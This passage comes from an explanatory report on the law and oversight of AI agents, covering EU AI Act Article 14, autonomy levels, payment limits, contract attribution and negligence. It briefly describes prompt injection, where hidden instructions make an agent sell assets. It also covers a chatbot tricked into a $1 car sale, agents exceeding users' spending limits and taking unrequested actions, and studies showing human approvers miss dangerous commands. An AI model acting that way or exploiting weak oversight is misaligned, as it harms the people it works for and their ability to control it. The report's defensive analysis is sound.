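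They separate planned adaptation, learning that alters the model itself, and drift that nobody planned. Applied to a recruitment agent, and with one further case of a provider adding a tool, the distinction gives these results:

| What happens | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses between the calendar and email tools on its documented list | No substantial modification, if the provider tested this |
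| It uses what the recruiter told it earlier in the same session | No substantial modification, if the provider tested this |
| The provider adds an unplanned tool that sends rejection letters | Probably a new assessment, since the recruiter may no longer be able to correct a ranking before it takes effect |
| The agent retrains its model each month on the recruiter's choices | Possibly a new assessment, unless the first one covered such learning |
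| Its stored notes on past hires gradually change how it ranks people | Unclear, and the provider may not notice |

In the final and hardest case, the agent might over six months store notes that the recruiter rarely interviews people with career gaps, and begin to rank those candidates lower. The provider has released no update and the employer has changed no settings, but a parent returning to work now has a worse chance than six months earlier.

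It is hard to prove that the agent has changed, because its results vary even when it hasn't. Suppose a tester runs one application 20 times in January and the agent shortlists it 14 times. In June, the agent shortlists it 9 times out of 20. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the figures were 140 and 90 out of 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But a tester who has only the June version and the 20 old results can't run the January agent another 180 times.

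Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to save versions of the agent's working state, including its tools, memory and rules, at set intervals. The provider would compare current behaviour with the behaviour it originally assessed, set a threshold that triggers a review, and keep a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the test in Article 3(23). They argue that without such records, a provider can't tell drift from ordinary variation.

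They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot satisfy the Act if nobody can trace its drift, because its provider could not demonstrate that oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring still met the requirements. In April 2026 they described this as the current legal position, but the high-risk duties did not yet apply. The Omnibus has since postponed those duties, so the conclusion will not affect recruitment agents until December 2027.

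The reasoning is convincing, but it applies only to high-risk agents whose changes leave no usable trace. A provider can avoid much of the problem by fixing the model version, restricting the tools and clearing the memory after each recruitment round, but the agent then never learns how the employer works. The problem is harder to avoid when several agents are combined because, according to Nannini and colleagues, nobody has yet published adequate methods for measuring their drift.

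Because planned changes don't require a new assessment, a provider could also write in its first assessment that the agent "adapts to the employer's preferences" and claim that this covers almost any later change. Regulators should accept such a statement only for the range of adaptation that the provider tested.

### Starting from what the agent does

Nannini and colleagues advise providers, before they classify anything, to list every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, and then to work out which laws each entry triggers. An agent that reads a mailbox raises questions about the confidentiality of communications whether its maker calls it an assistant or an accounting tool.

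For the invoice agent, the inventory might begin like this:

| Action | Data and connected systems | People affected | Main EU rules to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers' bills | Accounts and scanned bills, with some names and bank details | Suppliers and their staff | GDPR |
| Search the mailbox | All company email | Employees and anyone who writes to the firm | GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, which protects communications |
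| Email the timber merchant | Mailbox, with permission to send | The merchant's staff | The AI Act's transparency rules |
| Change the haulier's bank details | Supplier file | The haulier | GDPR, if the haulier is self-employed |
| Make payments | The bank's software | Suppliers and the firm | Payment-services law |

The list shows a problem that the description "accounting software" would hide. In guidance summarised by Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority adopted a rule of thumb that an agent should not do three things together without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action that affects people. The invoice agent does all three when it reads an email from a stranger, opens the supplier file and redirects £5,000. If the provider removed the tool for changing bank details, the agent could still do nearly all its other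 work.

The inventory also indicates that the agent is probably not high-risk, since paying a company's bills does not appear in Annex III. Nannini and colleagues find a gap here, because the EU's General Product Safety Regulation probably doesn't cover software sold on its own, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers cybersecurity rather than harm from a product that works as designed. So these product rules do not require the provider to show before sale that the agent pays the right people.

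A single new request could change the agent's class. If a self-employed builder asks the firm for 60 days' credit, the clerk might tell the agent to check the accounts and mailbox and say whether the builder is likely to pay. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use, but the agent needs no new tool to do it. It reads the same records as before and writes a short answer.

A list of actions can't fully replace intended purpose. Ranking applicants and summarising minutes would both be listed as "read files, write text", and they differ only in whom they affect and how the result is used. Nannini and colleagues include affected people in their inventory for this reason, and they also tell providers to ask what deployers will use the agent for. The law still requires providers to ask this, but a provider with the inventory can base its answer on what the agent can do as well as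 on its own sales materials.

The method works best when each tool is narrow. A provider can assess an action such as "pay a supplier already on file". If the agent has an unrestricted web browser, the browser's entry covers anything a website lets visitors do, from ordering timber to applying for a loan, so the provider would have to limit the sites before it could work out its duties.

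## Human oversight of systems built to work alone

Testing before sale can't show what an agent will do with every invoice or job application, so the EU AI Act relies on people to catch some of the mistakes that testing misses. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning that a person must be able to understand, supervise, interrupt or overrule them. But firms buy agents largely to save human attention, and an accounts clerk who has to read every payment before it goes out can't leave the agent to work alone.

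From December 2027, Article 14 will apply to an agent that ranks job applicants. It probably won't apply to the invoice agent, which isn't high-risk, but the firm still has to decide how closely to supervise it.

### What Article 14 requires

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable the people in charge to:

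- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

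*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, but not to be present. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer could therefore let an agent rank job applicants overnight, as long as a recruiter could understand and reverse the rankings before any rejection letters went out.

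The power to override an agent is of little use to someone who doesn't have time to check its work. If the clerk takes three minutes to process an invoice herself, and the firm receives 40 a day, the job takes her two hours. If she spends two minutes checking each of the agent's payments, the agent saves her only 40 minutes. If she spends 20 seconds, it saves her an hour and three quarters, but she won't have time to open the timber merchant's email. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that the cost of effective oversight can undermine an agent's main selling point.

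*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users of AI agents who must pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. They usually see the agent's proposal before forming their own view, which makes them more likely to agree with it.

### Approving steps, supervising the whole and setting limits

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions that oversight designers commonly give the human. A human "in the loop" approves each decision. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. A human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Limits set in advance fit best with this third position.

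| Kind of oversight | What the clerk does | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Confirms every payment before it goes out | The haulier's new account, if she notices it | She stops reading |
| Supervision of the whole | Watches a running list and stops the agent if something looks wrong | A series of odd payments | A single bad payment has gone before she reacts |
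| Limits set in advance | Caps payments at £2,000 and forbids changes to bank details | Anything outside the limits, even while she is away | Mistakes inside the limits, such as the cleaning company's duplicate |

Firms can combine the three, and commercial products increasingly do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms now let people review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action or redirect the agent midway, as well as approve or reject actions. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which a person changes the details or adds context. With the second option, the warehouse manager could hold the £8,000 payment and explain that the timber arrived damaged.

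### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have used graded scales of automation since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. The same invoice agent could work at any of them.

| Level | User's role | How the invoice agent would work |
|---|---|---|
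| 1 | Operator | The clerk pays the bills and asks the agent to find a purchase order or check a total |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the list between them, and she can take over any of the agent's bills |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks her which suppliers matter most and whether to accept a discount |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only in specified cases, such as a payment above £2,000 |
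| 5 | Observer | The agent handles every bill, and she can only monitor it |

(Mills's review of AI in consumer finance uses some of the same names for slightly different stages.)

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that only adds up totals all night has a lot of autonomy and very little agency. A firm worried about the haulier's £5,000 can therefore make the agent ask more often or remove its tool for changing bank details, and removing the tool takes up none of the clerk's attention.

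They suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, which other developers could use to assess its risks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to grade the agents they build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) uses a different five-level scale to argue that liability should move from users to developers as users lose control.

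A single level is too coarse to describe a whole agent, though. The invoice agent could reasonably read bills at level 5, pay small ones at level 4 and discuss the timber merchant's offer at level 3. Feng and colleagues also define autonomy by how the developer designed the agent to operate, which may differ from how people use it. If the clerk approves every request without reading it, an agent designed for level 4 is working at level 5.

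### How people supervise agents in practice

Most research on supervision concerns coding agents, which ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

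Anthropic tested whether people notice a harmful request. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

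Anthropic published these results to justify making that checker the default instead of human approval. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than a clerk handling her employer's money. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so they don't explain why people got worse as it went on. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

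Claude Code's users pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of the requests. Many rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but users who reject a plan have probably read some of it. This is a good reason to put the important choices in a plan, before the agent starts sending requests one at a time.

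Developers give a more flattering account of how they review agents' permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who checked each request called doing so "exhausting".

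People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

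That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user who stops a slow agent is watching it, but might still miss a wrong account number. The data also come from one company's customers, and Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories.

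Setting limits in advance should let people watch a system less closely, but they have to be willing to set them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions during a day of email and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

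Participants asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The figure was 53.9% for those who saw only the actions an AI model had flagged, and only about 40% for a third group, who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

The rules did little because the third group set 114 of their 140 to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The "never" rules stopped every unrequested action they covered. However, Yan added later participants only to the third group, and the gap between that group and the one with AI review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The simulation was also too short to show much about fatigue. Still, the comparison suggests that a firm gets little protection from a settings page if its employees leave everything on "ask".

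Trained professionals have this problem too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias.

These results matter for how a regulator checks compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a ranking agent has a stop button and that the recruiter using it attended a course on automation bias. But Anthropic's testers presumably had a working "no" button too, so having one doesn't ensure effective oversight. A regulator would learn more by putting some deliberately wrong rankings in the recruiter's queue and counting how many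 she corrects. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.

### Whether Article 14 can work for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 "naively" assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. It assumes that a person can follow the relevant behaviour in real time, although agents can work much faster than anyone reads and may interact with other agents. It also assumes that someone can halt the agent or reverse what it did. An automatic emergency stop needs a list of triggering events, which developers can't complete for an agent that meets new situations. Reversal needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible step.

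They also find a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider must design and explain oversight measures. The deployer must appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise, but in their view the Act does not clearly require the deployer to implement the provider's measures. That would be a serious omission, because the deployer is closest to what the agent does.

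The best reply is that Article 14 is more flexible than this criticism suggests. Nannini and colleagues stress that oversight must be commensurate with the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not require a recruiter to follow each step as it happens. A provider could make the ranking agent hold all its letters until the recruiter has reviewed the shortlist. She would then read one document instead of thousands of tool calls, and she could reverse any ranking before any candidate received a letter.

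Hacker and Holweg agree that oversight becomes harder as agents become more complex, and that real-time monitoring may become infeasible, but they see no great urgency to reform the Act. They would add rules or guidance for autonomous agents in high-risk uses that set minimum intervals between reviews, what each review must cover and how the deployer must record the results. A deployer would then know whether to check rankings daily or monthly, which Article 26 doesn't specify.

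The reply works for recruitment because a shortlist can wait until morning. It is weaker where an agent has to act immediately, or where each step looks harmless and the damage is visible only when the steps are taken together. Gardhouse and colleagues may be reading the Act too narrowly on the gap between providers and deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures, and refers to deployers organising their own resources to implement those measures. A court could well infer a duty to implement them, though the legislator could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

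### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software that acts on its own can need close control even if it does not interpret instructions. Some of the strictest controls on software apply to automated share trading, including trading by programs that follow fixed rules. The best-known failure involved a conventional program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's order router was processing 212 small orders from retail customers. Over 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders into the market and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) put the loss at more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted the firm.

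Knight's router still contained discontinued code, and a technician had failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers. The old code did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. Nobody had given the router an ambiguous instruction. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

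People at Knight were present and had the power to intervene, but this didn't help much because they didn't understand the fault and the router was placing well over a thousand trades a second. Only an automatic limit could have stopped the router quickly enough.

### The controls on automated trading

The SEC already had a market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain risk controls. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

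Finance Magnates' *A costly error* lists some of the controls the SEC found missing. Knight had not linked the account that received the trades to automated limits on its overall financial exposure. It lacked adequate procedures for installing and testing new code, and for guiding staff through a serious incident. Its chief executive had not certified that its controls complied with the rule. The SEC also criticised Knight's own reviews, which mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

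EU law has similar requirements in MiFID II, its main law on investment services, and a detailed 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading. Both apply to trading in which a computer determines details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. They apply whether a programmer wrote the trading rule or a neural network learned it.

| Control | In share trading | For the invoice agent |
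|---|---|---|
| Limits before anything goes out | US brokers must block orders beyond set credit or capital limits. EU firms must also limit the price, value and volume of orders | The harness caps each payment and the day's total |
| Testing | EU firms must test an algorithm before they use it and before each substantial update | The firm runs old and invented invoices through the agent whenever its model, prompt or tools change |
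| A means of stopping | EU firms must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately | One switch cancels queued payments and cuts off access to the bank |
| Named responsibility | A US broker's chief executive certifies the controls each year. In the EU, a person chosen by senior management approves each deployment | A named finance manager approves the agent's permissions and any change to them |

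Limits are the safeguard that carries over best to agents, because they work whatever caused the payment. A limit on the total is as important as a limit on each payment. Knight Capital lost its money through a huge number of trades, and a £2,000 cap on each payment would not stop an agent from making 100 mistaken payments of £1,900.

A stop switch only partly suits systems that work alone. An unfilled order is easy to cancel, but a bank transfer may go through within seconds. The firm could solve this by having the software that runs the model hold each payment for an hour, a delay that matters little when the bill is already overdue. The requirement that a named person be responsible for the system needs hardly any adaptation.

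Testing is less reassuring for an agent than for a trading program with fixed rules, because an agent that handles 500 invented invoices correctly may still misread the next real one.

Trading controls also depend on an order being a short, standard message with a price and a quantity. A payment is similar, so code can check it. But an email that accepts the timber merchant's £6,000 as full settlement has no field the harness can compare with a limit. The trading rules therefore suit the agent's banking much better than its emails to suppliers.

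### Traffic lights for three invoices

An agent doesn't need the same limits for every payment. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" scheme that ties the authorisation an agent needs to the risk of the task. The principal would choose in advance from standard grades of authority. Colours would communicate the grade to people, and machine-readable certificates would communicate it to other software. (They separately propose a list of legal acts that no agent may perform, which is a matter for contract law.)

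Hacker and Holweg don't define what each colour permits, so the firm has to decide. Green could mean that the agent may pay, amber that it prepares the payment and waits for a named person, and red that it must leave the payment to people. Three of the firm's invoices might then be handled as follows.

| Payment | What the harness checks | Colour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,200 to the cleaning company | Below £2,000, account on file, no equal payment to this supplier in the past five days | Green | The agent pays and records it |
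| £8,000 to the timber merchant | Above £2,000 | Amber | The agent attaches the merchant's email, and the warehouse manager decides |
| £5,000 to the haulier's new account | Account differs from the one on file | Red | Someone phones the haulier on its old number |

The haulier's payment gets the strictest treatment although it is smaller than the timber merchant's. The firm knows the merchant and can ask for any overpayment back, but money sent to a fraudster is probably lost. The check for an equal payment also marks the cleaning company's second bill amber if it arrives within five days, so a person will see the duplicate.

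In each case, the harness sets the colour from facts that ordinary code can verify, so the scheme doesn't depend on the model recognising a risky payment. But it can miss problems that those facts don't show. The timber bill is amber because of its size, so if the merchant had charged £1,800 for the damaged delivery and nobody had ticked the "disputed" box, the payment would have been green.

The colours can also show the other party what an agent is authorised to do. Hacker and Holweg give the example of Air Canada, whose website chatbot misled a customer about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Under their scheme, the chatbot could have signalled that it could give information and sell ordinary tickets, but not grant discounts. The invoice agent could signal that it may pay bills but not settle disputes, so the timber merchant would know to get a person's agreement before treating £6,000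 as the final price.

The clerk's workload depends on how many payments fall under each colour. If 33 of the 40 invoices are green, she and her colleagues can spend several minutes on each of the other seven. The firm could start with more payments marked amber and relax those rules as the agent proves reliable, similar to how Utah's acne pilot loosens its review in stages. But if a cautious manager marks everything amber, the clerk will be back to approving 40 payments a day. In Yan's study, 16 of the 35 people who set rules did something similar, choosing "ask" for all four kinds of action.

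## Who is bound by an agent's agreements and who pays for its harm

Payment limits and human reviewers won't catch every mistake. If the invoice agent emails the timber merchant to accept £6,000 as full settlement, the warehouse manager will want to know whether the firm can still reject the delivery. If the agent sends the haulier's £5,000 to a fraudster, the firm still owes the haulier and will look for someone to share the loss. Software can't own money or pay damages, so the law has to treat the agent's acts as those of some person or firm, which lawyers call attribution.

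Legislators settled most questions about who is bound by a contract that software makes before today's language models existed. It is less clear when a firm can escape an agreement it never expected its software to make, and when the company that built the software must pay for harm.

### Contracts that no person read

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every US state except New York has enacted in some form. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The term is misleading because the drafters regarded such a program as a tool. Their comments give the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. In one example, a computer orders goods when stock runs low, and the order is the act of the computer's owner.

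Section 14, as it appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent, as shoppers do when they order from a website. The drafters had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw that later programs might act autonomously and expected courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

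The act covers mistakes less fully. Under section 10, a person who types 100 instead of 10 can undo the order if the seller's system gave her no chance to correct it, provided she reports the mistake promptly and gives back what she received. A firm whose own software made the error can't use this rule and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and countries can choose whether to enact it. The model law, published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), expressly covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they don't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to take it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

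The guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three point to the firm with the overdue invoices, even if a software company runs the agent on its own servers. The guide also separates attribution from liability, so treating the £6,000 email as the firm's own doesn't settle whether the firm must honour it.

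Article 8, which is optional for countries that adopt the model law, allows a firm to disown some of its software's actions. The other party may not rely on an action if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes how a customer got a US car dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car, after telling it that every offer was irrevocable. The dealer would meet both conditions, because it could not have expected such a sale and the customer obviously knew that.

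The firm with the damaged timber would probably fail both. It told an agent to "clear" its bills, so it could reasonably have expected the agent to accept a discount. The merchant offered the discount and had no way of knowing that the warehouse manager wanted to reject the whole delivery. The firm would most likely have to honour the settlement unless the merchant knew, or should have known, that the agent had no authority to agree to it.

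Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, objects that reasonableness is an uncertain standard, especially for AI, where "the unexpected is to be expected". If that were taken literally, no company could claim surprise and Article 8 would be useless. A court would do better to ask whether the company should have expected this kind of deal. UNCITRAL's guide records a similar suggestion, that an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms.

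The EU has no general rule of this kind. Its E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but Hacker and Holweg point out that it has no rule for attributing the acts of fully autonomous systems. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent organisation of lawyers, adopted model rules that attribute a digital assistant's acts to the consumer who uses it, within limits. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for contracts between firms, but the institute had not approved them as of May.

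### Ether at 250 times the market price

Courts will sometimes undo a contract if one side made a serious mistake about its terms and the other side knew. When two programs make the contract, it is unclear who could have known about the mistake. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that set its prices from the orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

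On 19 April, Quoine's platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The market was nearly empty, so that was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

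Four of the five judges held that the trades were valid. They found that the two customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. Even if that mistake had counted, B2C2 would also have had to know about it. Both sides' programs were deterministic and could only do what a programmer had told them to, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew and at anything that he, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract was formed.

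The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit this. It accepted the trial judge's finding that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. That was easy to answer, because Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and pointed out that the same problem could arise if a mouse ate through a cable.

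The majority considered Mance's kind of test artificial. The traders had agreed to let programs make their contracts without keeping any right to review the deals, so a court should not give them one afterwards. *Contract Law and Technological Disruption* (Brownsword and DiMatteo, 2025) likewise treats the decision to rely on technology as central to the case.

### Whose knowledge counts when an agent chose the terms

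The majority could ask what Boonen was thinking because he had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, but nobody at the company that built the invoice agent chooses what the agent will offer a timber merchant.

Suppose the merchant also uses an agent, which has already offered to settle the £8,000 bill for £6,000. In its next message, the merchant's agent leaves off a zero and writes £600. The firm's agent accepts within seconds, and no person on either side sees the exchange until the next day.

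| Whose knowledge counts | Result for the £600 settlement |
|---|---|
| The engineers who built the firm's agent | They have never heard of the merchant, so the settlement stands |
| The clerk who started the agent | She was at lunch, so the settlement stands |
| The firm's agent, judged by what it had read | The £6,000 offer was in the mailbox, so a court might treat the firm as knowing about the mistake |
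| A reasonable person reading the same emails | She would notice the missing zero, so the merchant can escape |

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* identifies whose knowledge counts as the question that contract law now has to answer. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* doubts that the programmer's knowledge is the right test when a system learned its behaviour from data. That doubt seems justified, because under that test a firm could keep any windfall by buying its agent from someone else. Relying on the clerk's knowledge has a similar drawback, since the less she supervises the agent, the less she knows.

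The third option resembles agency law, which often treats a principal as knowing what its human agent knows. But a mailbox may hold thousands of messages, and it is hard to say which ones a language model "knew" about. A test based on what a reasonable person would have understood avoids that question. It seems the best of the four options, and is close to Mance's test and to the second condition in Article 8. UNCITRAL considered a separate rule on states of mind but left the matter to judges.

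Some scholars would avoid this problem. Gilbert + Tobin describes a proposal by Oliver to treat switching on an AI program as an open offer to contract on whatever terms the program offers. This is simple, but a user would have to pay even if the agent ignored her spending limit. In a study the firm cites, agents shopping for phones paid substantially more than the user's maximum about 10% of the time. Scholz would instead treat the software as a "constructive agent", so that courts could borrow from agency law without making the software a legal person. That would leave more room to limit the user's liability.

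### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies have argued that software is responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy did not allow refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

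British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the result did not depend on whether a programmer had written the wrong answer or a language model had generated it.

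The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on, rather than a contract made by the chatbot for a cheaper fare. Another airline might therefore have a defence if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gave one wrong answer. It would not have that defence if the chatbot had sold the customer a discounted ticket, because a seller must keep its contracts however careful it was.

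### Legal acts that no agent should perform

Hacker and Holweg want EU contract law to attribute an agent's declarations to the firm that deploys it. They would also stop the firm from relying on limits on the agent that outsiders could not see. If a firm told its agent never to settle disputes and the agent settled one with a merchant, the settlement would still bind the firm unless the merchant knew or should have known about the instruction. Their model is German company law, under which a company can't enforce internal limits on a director's powers against outsiders.

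This would protect people who deal with agents but put the firms that use them at risk. The greatest danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, an attacker might put a sentence in an email that makes the agent sell the firm's warehouse.

Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a statutory list of transactions that no agent may conclude, or that require extra safeguards. The list could include the sale of core assets, changes to a company's structure, and commitments above a standard value for the sector, such as €1 million. German law already sets such limits for people. Even an employee with a general commercial power of attorney can't sell the firm's land.

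A list of this kind would work well for the warehouse, since any buyer would know that an agent's signature was not binding. The €1 million threshold would do little for a firm whose overdue bills come to £14,200, because a much smaller contract could ruin it. The threshold would also be unfair to a seller who did not know that an agent was placing the order and then found the contract void. The list would also need a rule requiring agents to identify themselves.

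### The argument that nobody could have foreseen it

An agent can also harm people who never agreed to anything. Suppose a woman tells the agent that runs her home to cut the heating bill while she is away. It turns the boiler off during a hard frost. A pipe bursts, and part of the ceiling below falls on her neighbour and breaks his wrist.

To win a negligence claim against the company that built the agent, the neighbour must usually show that the company owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused his injury. Foreseeability can matter at each stage. The company might reply that nobody programmed the agent to turn off the boiler, and that no engineer could have predicted how it would combine a vague instruction, a price list and a wrong weather forecast to arrive at that step.

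Courts don't usually require a victim to show that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was badly burned when a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and exploded. Britain's highest court accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but awarded compensation because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable. Burst pipes in an unheated flat are just as foreseeable. Several experiments have also shown that agents act on vague instructions without asking for clarification, so a provider can hardly claim that this kind of error was unforeseeable.

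Developers have a stronger argument that a harm was unforeseeable when the kind of harm is itself new. LawAI's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that even then they should not benefit from their systems' unpredictability. It attributes the systems' opacity to developers' choices, since they often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making systems that people can interpret and predict.

The article proposes three changes or clarifications to American negligence law, limited to personal injury. Courts would keep existing rules on foreseeability where these already favour victims. They would adopt clear categories in which a developer owes a victim a duty, instead of deciding this case by case. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. The neighbour could then be sure that the company owed him a duty,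 but he could still lose if it had taken reasonable care.

The claim about developers' choices is too strong for the language model itself, because nobody yet knows how to build a fully transparent model that can do the same work. The claim is convincing for the software around the model. The company chose to let the agent turn off a boiler in winter, and one line of code could have kept the flat above 8°C whatever the model's output.

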